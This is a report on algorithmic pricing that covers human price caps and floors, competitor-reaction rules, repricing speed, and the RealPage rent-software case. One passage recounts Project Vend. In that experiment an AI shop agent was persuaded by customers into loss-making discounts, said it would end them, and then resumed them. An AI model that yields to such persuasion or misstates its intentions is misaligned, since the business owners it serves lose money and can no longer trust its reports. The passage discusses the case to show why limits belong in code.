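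Much of this would suit a retailer. The automatic switch-off would have stopped the price rises on the fly book, because a program that has raised a price by a quarter every day for ten days is almost certainly in a loop. A record of which program set which price lets a firm stop one program without stopping them all. The rule on blocked orders is a good model for handling a planner's request to go outside the price range.

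The kill function carries over less well to retail, because a trading firm can stop trading for an hour, but a supermarket can't sell anything without prices. A retailer therefore needs the fallback prices described above. Collars are also harder to set. A heavily traded share has a market price that changes by the second, while a rare book may have no recent sale to compare with. Marketplaces such as Amazon can provide a second check on prices, as exchanges do, but a shop that sells through its own website has to build that check itself.

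### When a person's limit improves the price

All these cases are reasons to set limits, but not tight ones. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, worked out when a human limit raises profit and when it lowers it. They started from a consulting project on petrol prices. Suppose the software recommends $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager refuses to go above $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The station then charges $5.00. If the software recommends less than $5.00, the manager follows the recommendation.

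The only assumption the analysis needs about profit is that it never rises as the price moves further from the best price. The running example satisfies this. If seller 2 keeps its price at 4, seller 1 sells 16 − 2p units at a price of p, and its best price is 4, which gives a profit of 32.

| Manager's cap | System's price | Profit without the cap | Profit with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 5 | 30 | 31.50 |
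| 3.50 | 5 | 30 | 31.50 |
| 3.50 | 4 | 32 | 31.50 |
| 2.50 | 5 | 30 | 27.50 |

A cap above the best price can only help. A cap below it helps when the system's pricing error is larger than the manager's error in setting the cap, and hurts otherwise. Over many decisions, the gain from a cap is the average difference between the loss at the system's price and the loss at the cap, on the occasions when the cap takes effect. The ideal fixed cap is the best price, with no safety margin, but a manager who needs the software does not know that price.

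A manager's cap becomes less useful as the software gets more data. Chen and colleagues give conditions for when a cap helps a system that estimates the right value by averaging past records. Suppose single records scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1, and the cap is always 0.2 too low. With 12 records or fewer, the cap improves the result because the system's own error is large. With 25 or more, the cap makes the result worse because the system's error has shrunk while the cap is still 0.2 too low.

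So a human limit adds nothing in the long run if the software's errors shrink towards zero. Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which the errors persist, and all three are common in pricing.

**The software ignores competitors.** Suppose it estimates seller 1's sales from seller 1's price alone. If the two sellers' past prices always moved together, each seller appears to lose only one unit for every increase of 1 in its price, and the software recommends 6, the joint-profit price. If past prices were unrelated and averaged 4, it recommends 4. With a correlation of 0.5, it recommends 4.67. Nobody chose a collusive price in the first case; the recommendation resulted from a gap in the data.

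Price matching, in which the manager never charges more than the competitor, recovers much of the lost profit. When the competitor charges 4, the software charges 6 and earns 24, while matching earns 32. Chen and colleagues prove that matching earns more than the software's price as long as the competitor's price is not far below the competitive price. With a correlation of 0.5 and an average past price of 4, this holds when the competitor charges more than 2.67. The proof assumes the competitor's price is fixed, but a competitor that expects to be matched may have less reason to cut its price.

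**The software uses the wrong demand model.** Chen and colleagues consider a product that costs 1 to supply and whose sales fall along a curve as the price rises. The software fits a straight line to sales at test prices from 1 to 10 and recommends about 5.05. The best price is 4, so the error costs roughly 5% of profit. An analyst without a model notes which test price earned most, here 5, and restricts the software to the range between the test prices on either side, 4 and 6. That range contains both the best price and the software's recommendation, so the limit changes nothing in this example. It starts to matter when the test prices reach much further above cost and the straight line fits worse. The analyst's method works best with a few prices that each run for a long time, as is usual in shops. With many test prices and few sales at each, the analyst is more likely to pick the wrong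 one.

**The data contain errors.** If one record in ten is 5 units too high, the average is 0.5 too high, however many records there are. A cap then helps even if it lies up to 0.5 below the highest true value. The larger the errors, the further off a cap can be and still be better than no cap. This case applies most directly to accidents like the penny sale, though Chen and colleagues mean systematic errors in sales records rather than a program that fails for an hour.

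### What a narrow range hides

The analysis by Chen and colleagues treats each price as a separate decision, so it leaves out how a limit affects the data the system learns from next. Suppose again that seller 2 stays at 4, and that seller 1's sales vary at random by about 2 units around 16 − 2p. A system that alternates between prices of 3 and 5 for 100 rounds estimates the effect of price on sales, which is really 2, with a standard error of 0.2. If it alternates between 3.80 and 4.20 instead, the standard error after 100 rounds is 1, too large to be of much use. Because this range is one-fifth as wide, the system needs 25 times as many rounds, or 2,500, to reach the same precision. If the price never leaves the floor, the system learns nothing about how customers respond to price.

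A price floor can also mislead the system if the log records the wrong price. Say the system proposes 3.50, a floor of 4 overrules it, and seller 1 sells 8 units. If the log pairs the 8 units with the proposed price, the system learns that a price of 3.50 sells 8 units, when it would sell 9. The log needs to record the price customers paid. Programs that learn by trial and error have a related problem. Every proposal below the floor earns the same reward, so the program cannot rank them, and if the firm later lowers the floor, its estimates for the newly allowed prices are wrong. Firms can reduce these problems by deliberately widening the price range for a few products or weeks.

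### A range as a competitive move

Rivals respond to a price floor as they would to any other price commitment. In the running example, each seller's best reply to a price of 5 is 4.25. If both sellers set a floor of 5, the floor rules out that reply, and both charge 5.

| Floors | Prices (1 and 2) | Profit (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 32 and 32 |
| Seller 1 at 4.29 | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.14 and 33.15 |
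| Seller 1 at 5 | 5 and 4.25 | 31.25 and 36.13 |
| Both at 5 | 5 and 5 | 35 and 35 |

Both sellers earn more when each has a floor of 5 than when neither has a floor, but each earns more without its own floor, whatever the other does. Floors this high therefore need an agreement, which competition law would treat as price fixing, or some other reason for both sellers to keep them. A lower floor, between 4 and about 4.57, raises seller 1's profit as long as seller 2 sees seller 1's price and raises its own in response. The most profitable floor, 4.29, leads to the same prices as the small penalty per unit in the previous section.

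Floors guarantee a fairly high price, but they also make the highest price harder to keep because they weaken retaliation. Without floors, sellers can hold a price of 6 only if they put a weight of at least 0.53 on future profit. With floors of 5, a seller that undercuts can charge no less than 5, which earns it 40 instead of 36 that round. Afterwards both sellers charge 5 and earn 35 each, only 1 less than before. Holding 6 therefore takes a weight of at least 0.8.

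A range of 3 to 6 includes both the competitive price and the joint-profit price, so it can't by itself prevent collusion. A ceiling of 5 would rule out 6 but still allow a price well above the competitive one. A ceiling of 4 would stop collusion entirely, but whoever sets it must know the competitive price and adjust the ceiling as that price changes. If the cost of supplying a unit rises to 1, a ceiling left at 4 holds both sellers below the new competitive price of 4.67.

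### Limits in words and limits in code

In older systems, a price limit is always set in code or in a form field. A language-model agent can instead receive its limit in the prompt, for example as an instruction never to sell below cost. Whether the model follows that instruction can depend on everything else in its context, including messages from customers. A limit in code is checked after the model has proposed a price, so the result of the check doesn't depend on how persuasive those messages were.

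Most of the evidence on whether agents keep to price limits stated in words is indirect. The pricing experiments in the previous sections measured the effects of goals and warnings, not how often agents broke a stated floor or ceiling. They show that instructions change prices by unpredictable amounts, sometimes too little and sometimes almost down to cost. Agents may do better with a stated floor, because a specific number is easier to follow than a general warning.

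In Anthropic's shop experiment, *Project Vend*, an agent instructed to make a profit sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into handing out discount codes. After one customer questioned the discounts, the agent said it would end them, but it resumed them within days. Newer models may well resist better, but a firm that relies on an instruction in a prompt has to test it again with every new model, against people trying to get around it.

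A floor on the list price, even when enforced in code, doesn't account for discount codes, free delivery or a free second item, so the check has to apply to what the customer finally pays. The check also fails if the agent can edit the range, which is easy to overlook when the same marketplace account can change both prices and limits. The agent's account should be able to propose prices but not change the limits.

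## Reactions to competitors' prices and the speed of repricing

Two systems with the same goal and price range can charge very different prices if only one responds to competitors. A reaction rule, which sets how a system's price depends on competitors' prices, also influences those competitors, because a seller that expects a response will choose a different price than one that doesn't.

### Common rules and who writes them

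Most written reaction rules are versions or combinations of these:

- match: charge what the competitor charges
- undercut: charge a fixed amount or percentage less than the competitor
- follow with a lag: match or undercut, but only after a delay, such as the next morning
- punish: keep a high price while the competitor does the same, and drop sharply if the competitor cuts
- reset upwards: undercut until the price reaches a low point, then jump back to a high price and start again

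An employee of the seller normally picks the rule in a dashboard that a marketplace or software vendor supplies. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, describe such tools as sets of if-then rules and report that they remain far more common in online retail than complex AI. Sellers often write one rule for when they hold the Buy Box, the slot on a marketplace page that goes to a single seller's offer, and another for when they don't.

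Vendors also supply ready-made strategies and advice, but their interests differ from buyers'. A marketplace that takes a commission earns more when prices are higher, and a software firm keeps its clients longer if they avoid price wars.

In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown noted that Repricer.com charged $249 a month to react to competitors within 90 seconds and $79 a month for hourly repricing. Two shops with the same software can therefore react at different speeds. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* notes that third-party tools let even small sellers respond automatically.

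Tools that react to competitors' prices use prices that anyone can look up, unlike software that draws on competitors' private data. A program can also learn a reaction rule by trial and error, without anyone writing it.

### A slow seller and a fast one

In the running example, each seller sells 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. Suppose seller 1 sets its price once a week, while seller 2 can reprice within minutes.

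If seller 2 maximises its profit at every moment, it responds to seller 1's price p1 with its best reply, 3 + p1/4. Seller 1 can foresee this, so it can work out that it will sell 12 − 2p1 + (3 + p1/4) = 15 − 1.75p1 units. Its profit is highest at a price of 4.29, and seller 2 then charges 4.07. Both prices are above the competitive price of 4. Whenever seller 1 raises its price, seller 2 raises its own by a quarter as much, so seller 1 loses fewer customers than it would if seller 2's price stayed fixed.

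Seller 2 can earn more by committing to a rule beforehand. If it always matches seller 1's price, each seller sells 12 − p1 units at any price seller 1 picks. Seller 1 then sets the price for both and chooses 6, the price that maximizes their joint profit. If seller 2 always undercuts by 1, seller 1 sells 11 − p1 units and earns the most by charging 5.50. Seller 2 charges 4.50, sells 8.5 units and earns 38.25, more than the 36 it would earn in a cartel.

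| Seller 2's rule | Prices (1 and 2) | Profits (1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None, both sellers move at once | 4 and 4 | 32 and 32 |
| Best reply to seller 1's price | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.14 and 33.15 |
| Match | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 |
| Undercut by 1 | 5.50 and 4.50 | 30.25 and 38.25 |
| Undercut by 10% | 5.45 and 4.91 | 32.73 and 37.49 |

The sellers make no agreement in these cases, and seller 1 considers only its own profit for the week. All prices are within the range 3 to 6. The undercutting rules even look competitive, because seller 2 always charges less than seller 1.

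When seller 2 undercuts by 1, seller 1 earns 30.25, less than it would at the competitive price. Seller 1 can't earn more by cutting its price, because if it went back to 4, seller 2 would charge 3 and seller 1 would earn 28.

All of this depends on seller 2 leaving its rule alone. When seller 1 charges 6, a manager at seller 2 could switch off the matching rule, charge 4.50 and earn 40.50 until seller 1's next weekly review. Once seller 1 learned to expect that, it would stop charging 6. Seller 2 has much less to gain from abandoning the rule that undercuts by 1. When seller 1 charges 5.50, seller 2's best price is 4.38, which earns 38.28, only 0.03 more than the rule does.

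### Fast and slow retailers in the United States

The best evidence on reaction speed in ordinary retail comes from allergy medicine prices. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without identifying them. Retailers A and B changed prices at any hour of the week, C changed them in the early morning, and D and E changed them just after midnight on Sundays.

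The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. When D changed a product's price, A made 0.77 more changes to its own price for that product over the next 72 hours, on top of an average of 5.7. B made 0.32 more, on top of 0.9. Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which D changed a price with weeks in which it could have but did not, and looked at the days before and after each Sunday, so a shared change in costs is unlikely to explain the result. The count shows that A and B reacted, but it includes both cuts and rises, so it does not show which rule they used.

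Faster retailers also charged less for identical products. To estimate how this affected overall prices, Brown and MacKay built a model in which D and E set prices first, then C, then B and finally A, each responding to those before it. They compared the model's prices with those in a market where all five set prices at the same time.

| Retailer | Can reprice | Price compared with A | Model's price rise from unequal speeds |
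|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – | 4.5% |
| B | Within the hour | 6.6% higher | 10.1% |
| C | Daily | 9.6% higher | 5.1% |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher | 1.9% |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher | 1.7% |

In the model, the average price is 5.2% higher than with simultaneous pricing, and the retailers' combined profit is 9.6% higher. Retailer A's profit rises most, by 22%. Even the cheapest retailer charges more than it would if none had a speed advantage.

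These effects come from a fitted model with several rough assumptions. The researchers had no sales data, so they estimated market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They also assumed that each fast retailer reacts before the slower one makes meaningful sales, but the measured reactions took two to three days. Slower reactions leave more of the week for the usual competition, so the true effect of speed is probably somewhat smaller. Retailers D and E may also be expensive for reasons unrelated to timing, such as loyal customers. The model accounts for some of this, so speed explains only a small part of their high prices in its results.

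### Speed and commitment together

In the retailer study, the fast firm always plays its best response. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study what happens if the fast firm can also commit to a pricing rule for many periods. They argue that pricing software provides this commitment because firms rewrite their rules far less often than the software changes prices. Vendors advertise that customers can "set it and forget it".

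The model has one fast firm and one slow rival that cares only about its profit in the current period. This assumption is deliberately unfavourable to high prices because tacit collusion requires sellers who value future profit. If prices still rise, collusion can't be the reason. The fast firm chooses a target price for itself and another for the rival. It charges its own target price if the rival does the same, and otherwise switches to its best reply. The rival therefore charges its target price only if doing so earns it at least as much as its best alternative, and the fast firm picks the pair of prices that maximises its own profit within that constraint.

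In the running example, seller 1's best alternative is to charge 4.29, which earns it 32.14. Seller 2 does best by charging 5.79 as long as seller 1 charges 6.37. Seller 1 still earns 32.14, so it loses nothing by charging 6.37, and seller 2 earns 39.33. Seller 1's price is above the cartel price of 6, which sends some of its customers to seller 2. The two sellers sell 11.84 units in total, compared with 12 in a cartel, and buyers are slightly worse off than under a cartel.

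In Brown and MacKay's own example, the products are closer substitutes and the effect is larger. The competitive price is 1 and the cartel price is 2. With instant reactions and full commitment, the fast firm charges 1.93, its rival charges 2.15, and the fast firm's profit is 61% above the competitive level. If the fast firm cannot commit, it charges only 1.05 and its rival charges 1.14. If a firm can commit but has no speed advantage, it charges 1.14 and its rival charges 1.05.

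The effect weakens gradually as the fast firm's speed advantage or commitment weakens. Brown and MacKay measure speed by the fraction of the rival's pricing period that remains after the fast firm has reacted. This fraction is three quarters for a firm that reprices every 15 minutes against a rival that reprices hourly. With full commitment, the fast firm earns more than its share of cartel profit once the fraction exceeds about half. Adding rivals also weakens the effect, but slowly, and with ten slow rivals prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

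The rule can raise prices even if the rival doesn't know about it. In another version of the model, the rival only tries prices and moves in whichever direction has raised its profit, while the fast firm charges a fixed percentage of the rival's price. In the running example, if seller 2 always charges 10% less than seller 1, seller 1 earns 30.40 at a price of 4, 31.73 at 4.50 and 32.50 at 5, so its experiments lead it up to 5.45. If seller 2 stayed at 4 instead, seller 1 would earn 32, 31.50 and 30 at those prices and would return to 4. In one of Brown and MacKay's simulations, prices settled within about 20 periods. Rules this simple never pushed the rival's price above the cartel price.

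There is less evidence that firms do this. The paper is theoretical, and MacKay told WTOP (*What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, 2026) that the research did not explore which companies use the practice. The closest real case in the paper is the US Federal Trade Commission's allegation, in its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, that the company can detect price changes almost anywhere online within hours and reacts to them automatically.

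The model also assumes that the rival stays slow. The rival might do so under the best-reply threat, because Seller 1 earns 32.14 as the slow seller and would earn 32 if both sellers were equally fast, so it has no reason to pay for speed. A seller that loses money to a rule that undercuts by 1 would have a reason to pay, and $249 a month is a small price for catching up.

Marketplaces can decide which sellers reprice fastest, since they control how often sellers may change prices and which software they may use. In Brown and MacKay's model, a marketplace that puts at least as much weight on buyers as on sellers would give no seller an advantage in speed or commitment. One that aims only to maximize sellers' combined profit would give one seller full commitment and a speed advantage of about 0.8. A marketplace that also sells its own products, as Amazon does, has a reason to keep the advantage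 for itself.

### When both sellers follow rules

Two reaction rules can together produce outcomes that neither seller would have predicted from its own rule. If both sellers match, a starting price of 6 holds until one seller drops to 5, and then the price stays at 5 because neither rule ever raises it. If both undercut, the price falls until one seller reaches its floor. With floors of 3, each seller ends up earning 27.

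Sellers can avoid the floor by adding an upward reset. Suppose two sellers take turns, each undercuts the other by 0.50, and whoever faces a price of 4 jumps back to 6. The price then falls in steps from 6 to 4, returns to 6 and repeats the cycle. The price averages 5 over a full cycle, and each seller earns an average of 34 a round, halfway between the competitive profit and the joint profit. Leon Musolff has found rules of this kind on Amazon, where, according to Brown and MacKay's summary of his work, independent sellers show some commitment to their pricing rules, including those that undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price. A buyer who checks such a market for a day sees constant price cuts. Either seller can restart the cycle without contacting the other.

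Rules can also keep prices high without any visible cycle. Suppose both sellers set their price at 2 + 0.6 × (rival's price). Starting from 4, prices rise to 4.40, then 4.64, and settle at 5, where each seller earns 35. Neither gains by abandoning its rule, because if seller 2 keeps its rule, seller 1 sells 14 − 1.4p1 units at a price of p1 and earns the most at 5. Brown and MacKay prove that simple rules of this type can support almost any pair of prices, including the cartel's. The rules contain no threat or sudden punishment, and without detailed knowledge of demand an outsider can't distinguish them from ordinary competitive responses, such as 3 + 0.25 × (rival's price).

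Prices settle only if the product of the two multipliers is less than 1. The product is 0.36 here, but it was 1.27 for the two sellers of the $23 million book about flies.

Evidence from the German petrol market suggests that it matters whether both sellers automate. According to Brown and MacKay, Assad and co-authors found that German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms changed prices more often and charged more. In places with two stations, an early version of the study found higher prices only where both had adopted. A speed advantage alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should raise prices somewhat when a single station adopts. Rules on both sides could explain it, and so could programs that learned to collude. Prices alone can't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same pattern.

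### What the dashboard suggests

Vendors influence which rules sellers choose. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested the size of this influence in an experiment in December 2025. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 966, who played in fixed pairs. Each pair competed to sell one unit per period at a whole-number price from 2 to 10, with no costs. The seller with the lower price made the sale, and a coin toss settled ties. The sellers took turns repricing.

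Participants chose pricing rules instead of setting each period's price themselves. Each picked a starting price, a rule for periods after winning the sale, a rule for periods after losing it, and what to do at the ends of the price range. These choices allow 67,068 distinct strategies. The rules ran unchanged for 50 periods, and participants could revise them between the five games. Each seller earns an average of 1 per period at the competitive price of 2, and 5 at a price of 10. Two sellers can keep the price at 10 if both keep their price after a win and match the rival's price after a loss, because a seller that cuts to 9 wins only until the other matches.

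Six groups had the same options but different dashboards.

| Dashboard | Average price compared with the plain dashboard |
|---|---|
| Plain dashboard with a neutral chatbot | No significant difference |
| Warning about price wars | Higher |
| Warning and a chatbot that encouraged profitable strategies | Higher |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made strategies | Higher |
| Warning and a one-click matching strategy starting at 10 | Highest |

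A few sentences of text raised prices. The chatbot that encouraged profitable strategies did not add to this effect. The one-click strategy had a larger effect than the warning alone, probably because it gave both sellers the same starting point. Prices changed little within a game after the first ten periods, so the starting price largely determined the outcome, as it does when two sellers match each other's prices.

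Hillenbrand and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models. Models with a reasoning mode often chose matching strategies and settled on higher prices than people did, while models without one more often undercut and ended at low prices.

The participants were not professional sellers, and the cheaper seller took every sale, which makes undercutting more tempting than it is in most shops. Sellers also couldn't edit a rule during a game, so they were more firmly committed to it than a shop whose staff can change a rule at any time. Even so, whoever writes the default text and default rule has real influence over prices. A firm that chooses a vendor's recommended strategy should find out what happens if its main competitor chooses the same one.

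### Limits on speed

In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law can't deal with harm that arises without collusion and that governments should regulate when and how firms set prices. They consider limiting how often firms may change prices and banning algorithms that rely on rivals' prices.

Limiting how often sellers can reprice reduces the advantage of speed. In the earlier example, seller 1 sets its price weekly and seller 2 matches it. If seller 2 keeps its previous week's price for a fraction s of the week before matching, the price settles at 12 / (2 + s).

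| Seller 2 matches after | Price of both sellers | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 | 36 |
| One day | 5.60 | 35.84 |
| Half a week | 4.80 | 34.56 |
| A full week | 4 | 32 |

Limiting seller 2 to one price change a day barely helps, because it can still react to seller 1 for most of the week. The limit has to remove the difference in when the sellers can change prices, for example by letting both do so once a week at the same hour.

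A limit that slows only one firm can raise prices. Byrne and co-authors studied a petrol retailer that lost its quick view of rivals' prices after a legal settlement. According to Brown and MacKay, the study found that the resulting difference in speed raised prices. Prices also rise in the running example, from 4 when both sellers are equally fast to 4.29 and 4.07 when one becomes slower.

Equal speed does not guarantee competitive prices either. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and it publishes the prices for drivers. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, report that this scheme, FuelWatch, has long been disputed but that most academic studies link it to higher prices and tacit collusion. German stations must also report their prices but can change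 them at any time, and a study by Montag and co-authors found that this made the market more competitive.

Limits on how often sellers can change prices do little to make them less patient. For a firm that discounts profit at 10% a year, each pricing round would have to last more than six years before the threat of retaliation became too weak to sustain a price of 6. Collusion between patient sellers is just as feasible under a daily or weekly limit, and a shared repricing timetable makes each price cut easy to spot.

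Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two Q-learning pricing programs that repriced at random moments. They varied how often the two repriced at the same time and what each could observe. To test for retaliation, they forced one program to cut its price at the end of training and compared the other's response with that of untrained programs.

| What the program observes | Effect of repricing at different times |
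|---|---|
| No rival prices | High prices disappear |
| The rival's average price since the program last repriced | High prices need mostly simultaneous repricing |
| The rival's current price | High prices persist |

These results seem to contradict the retailer study, in which prices are higher when firms reprice at different times. The difference is that random timing gives neither program a lasting speed advantage, while the fast retailers always moved after the slow ones. In both studies, high prices are most robust when a seller can react to its rival's current price. The simulations cover only two sellers and one family of learning methods, but they suggest that regulators should avoid having sellers reprice at the same fixed times and that random delays could help.

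A government can also limit price rises alone. In 2011, Austria restricted petrol stations to one price rise a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Such a rule makes prices easier for drivers to follow. It also gives stations a reason to start high, because a station that sets its noon price too high can cut it within minutes, while one that sets it too low must wait until the next day to raise it.

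The limit also makes a price cut riskier when the competitor has fast software. If a seller cuts from 6 to 4.50 just after noon, it earns at a rate of 40.50 until the rival matches and 33.75 for the rest of the day, since neither can raise its price again. Keeping the price at 6 would have earned 36. The cut pays only if the rival takes more than a third of the day to match it. Drivers may still gain from the rule, but fast matching discourages price cuts, and a limit on rises does not slow matching.

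### Bans on using rivals' prices

A ban on using rivals' prices would rule out matching, undercutting and every other rule in the examples above. It would be hard to enforce completely, because a seller can learn something about its rivals from its own sales. When both sellers charge 6, seller 1 sells 6 units. If seller 2 cuts its price to 4.50, seller 1's sales fall to 4.5 units. A program that lowers its price whenever sales drop by a quarter retaliates without reading any competitor's price, although it also reacts to an ordinary slow week.

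High prices can also arise when neither side retaliates or observes the other. This happened with a pair of learning programs in Bichler and colleagues' simulations and with the software that ignores competitors in Chen and colleagues' analysis. A ban would push more firms towards such software. Conjeaud and colleagues' results suggest that the ban would work better if firms also repriced at different times, because high prices disappeared when programs saw no rival prices and rarely repriced together.

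Firms also have good reasons to watch competitors. Chen and colleagues found that matching their prices can make up for a poor demand model. Buyers can benefit as well. When one shop passes on a fall in its costs, a rival that matches within minutes gives the lower price to customers who never compare shops. If the rival reviewed its prices weekly, those customers might wait several days for it.

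A less drastic option is to restrict sellers to older or averaged data on rivals' prices. A system that uses only last week's average can still track a general fall in costs, but it can't respond to a single price cut before the competitor has gained from it. The drawback is that buyers would get matched prices later. A firm could also adopt this restriction on its own, but it might lose sales for a few days whenever a competitor cuts its price.

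Exempting price cuts, so that sellers can follow a rival down but never up, can lock in a high price in the running example, even though it looks like an easy way to keep the benefit. Suppose both sellers charge 5 and each matches cuts but ignores rises. A seller that drops to 4.50 earns 33.75 instead of 35 because the other follows immediately, and a seller that goes up to 5.50 earns 33 because the other stays at 5. Neither gains by changing its price, and the same is true at every shared starting price from 4 to 6.

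## Settings and data supplied by a shared software vendor

Competitors that license the same pricing software get many of their settings from the same vendor. In the earlier example, two sellers both gained from a price floor of 5, but only if something stopped each from dropping its own floor. A vendor can do this by building the floor into the product it sells to both, without the sellers having to communicate.

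The vendor may also choose the goal and the data the model learns from, and design the procedure for accepting or refusing a recommendation. That procedure matters because both sellers have a reason to refuse. If the vendor recommends a price of 5 to each, either one could earn about 3% more by undercutting the other. That gain is small, so a procedure that requires a manager to spend some time and argue with a superior may be enough to prevent a refusal.

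### RealPage's three products

The best-documented vendor is RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, whose software recommends apartment rents. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued it under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants, including Greystar, Camden and Willow Bridge. Their amended complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), draws on internal documents and testimony and describes the software almost setting by setting. RealPage settled before trial, so the government's account of how the software worked remains an allegation.

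RealPage put its own share of the market for such software at 80% or more. It sold three products.

| Product | Origin | Source of data on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| YieldStar | Older system, built up from three acquisitions | Private lease records from competing landlords, used to calculate prices |
| AI Revenue Management (AIRM) | Successor to YieldStar | The same records, used both to train the model and to calculate prices |
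| Lease Rent Options (LRO) | Bought in 2017 | Mostly rents the landlord types in each week, from public websites or from competitors directly |

AIRM and YieldStar priced about 3 million apartments but could draw on records from more than 16 million, because landlords who used RealPage's other products had also agreed to share their data. The records covered the rent each tenant paid after discounts, the length of the lease, renewals and future occupancy. Public listings show a competitor's asking rents but not its renewal rents.

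RealPage used these records to train AIRM. Three or four times a year, it ran millions of leases and applications through a machine-learning model, then applied the resulting estimates of supply and demand to clients across the country. Competing buildings therefore tended to react to the same event in the same way.

The software also used private data when it calculated a recommendation for a particular building. Each night it compared the building's leasing with a forecast and used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent. Even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance, the software recommended an increase when the lowest and highest rents among those competitors had gone up. If a building had too few records of its own, the software used records from a similar building nearby. One of the country's largest landlords relied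 on such records at more than 80% of its properties. Two rivals using records from the same buildings would get similar demand estimates and similar rents.

Competitors' data could still raise prices when a manager rejected the recommended rent. The manager set one rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments), and the software used it to calculate a price for each apartment, start date and lease length. If many apartments were likely to fall vacant in the same month a year ahead, the software set a higher price for a lease ending that month. When a setting called market seasonality was on, this calculation included competitors' expiring leases as well as the landlord's own. The adjustment could raise a price but never lower it, and it applied whether or not the manager had accepted the recommendation.

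### Limits that worked in one direction

AIRM and YieldStar calculated a price range for each floor plan from the rents of competing buildings. The software could recommend rents above the range but never below it.

Suppose a model without limits would recommend a price of 80 half the time and 120 the other half, an average of 100. A floor of 90 with no ceiling raises the lower price to 90 and the average to 105. Adding a ceiling of 110 brings the average back to 100. A floor that looks like an ordinary precaution can therefore raise the average price when there is no matching ceiling.

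The effects of symmetric price limits cancel out only if the limits are centered on the right price. If the market weakens or strengthens while the limits stay the same, they may no longer be centered on that price.

| Market | Recommendations, equally likely | Average without limits | Floor of 90 only | Limits of 90 and 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 and 120 | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| Weak | 70 and 110 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
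| Strong | 90 and 130 | 110 | 110 | 100 |

With symmetric limits, rent averages 100 over a full cycle, the same as with no limits, but renters in a weak market still pay 10 more than they otherwise would. The floor alone also raises rent by 10 in a weak market, but it doesn't lower rent in a strong one.

RealPage's floor also differed from the cost-based floors described earlier because it followed competitors' rents. If every building in a neighbourhood used the software, it would never recommend a rent below the cheapest building's, and when that building raised its rent, the floor for the others would rise too.

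The floor could also set off another guardrail, called revenue protection. Suppose the floor is $1,800 a month and a landlord could fill ten empty apartments at $1,500 but only six at $1,800. No permitted rent fills all ten, so the software lowers its target to six leases and recommends the best price for those. The landlord collects $10,800 a month instead of $15,000. When a client complained in June 2023 that rents weren't falling despite many vacancies, RealPage explained that the model predicted more revenue from leasing fewer units at higher prices. That can be true. If only seven apartments would rent at $1,500, they would bring in $10,500, less than six at $1,800. But clients could not turn revenue protection off, even when they thought lower rents would earn them more.

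Under another guardrail, the software treated a floor plan as sold out once it reached its target occupancy, even if apartments were still available, and recommended the highest rent among competing buildings. A floor plan's rent could jump from $1,900 to $2,400 overnight. Before 2022, the rule used 95% of the landlord's own highest recent rent. RealPage at least considered changing the new version because it made prices volatile.

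A feature called the governor handled day-to-day changes. When the newly calculated price was expected to bring in more revenue than the day before, the software recommended it. If revenue was expected to fall, the software recommended the recent average price instead of the one it had calculated.

### How recommendations became rents

Each morning a property manager could accept the rent recommended by RealPage's software, keep the previous day's rent or enter another. Managers could accept recommendations for many floor plans at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a written business reason for each. The reasons went to a pricing advisor, usually a RealPage employee. If the advisor disagreed, the question went to the manager's superior. One client complained that RealPage had made it hard to do anything except accept the recommendations.

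By default, the software's auto-accept feature put recommendations into effect without anyone approving them each morning, as long as they changed the rent by no more than 3% a day and 8% a week. Four weeks of increases at the weekly limit would raise the rent by 36%. The landlord could change these limits or switch the feature off, but RealPage trained its advisors to persuade clients to widen them. If a client refused auto-accept, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, which has no immediate effect. After that, they only had to persuade the client to widen the limits.

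The vendor also influenced the goal. Landlords who used the advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to adjust leasing agents' commissions to match. In at least 683 postal areas, a single advisor was responsible for properties managed by different landlords.

Competing landlords also told each other about their settings. In January 2018, Willow Bridge's head of revenue management asked her counterpart at Greystar how Greystar used auto-accept, and received its daily and weekly limits and the days when auto-accept applied. A competitor that knows those limits knows how far Greystar's rents can move without a person's approval.

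How closely managers followed the software is hard to measure. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases on average from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which Lieff Cabraser wrote for renters in a private suit, claimed that RealPage told landlords to accept recommendations at least 80% of the time.

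The wider measures are weak evidence on their own, though the Department of Justice argues that they show the software's influence. On a $2,000 apartment, 5% is $100 either way, and two experienced managers pricing the same building separately might often come that close. The narrow measure is also flawed because it counts a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent whenever the recommended change was under 1%. Neither figure shows what the managers would have charged without a recommendation.

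### The defence

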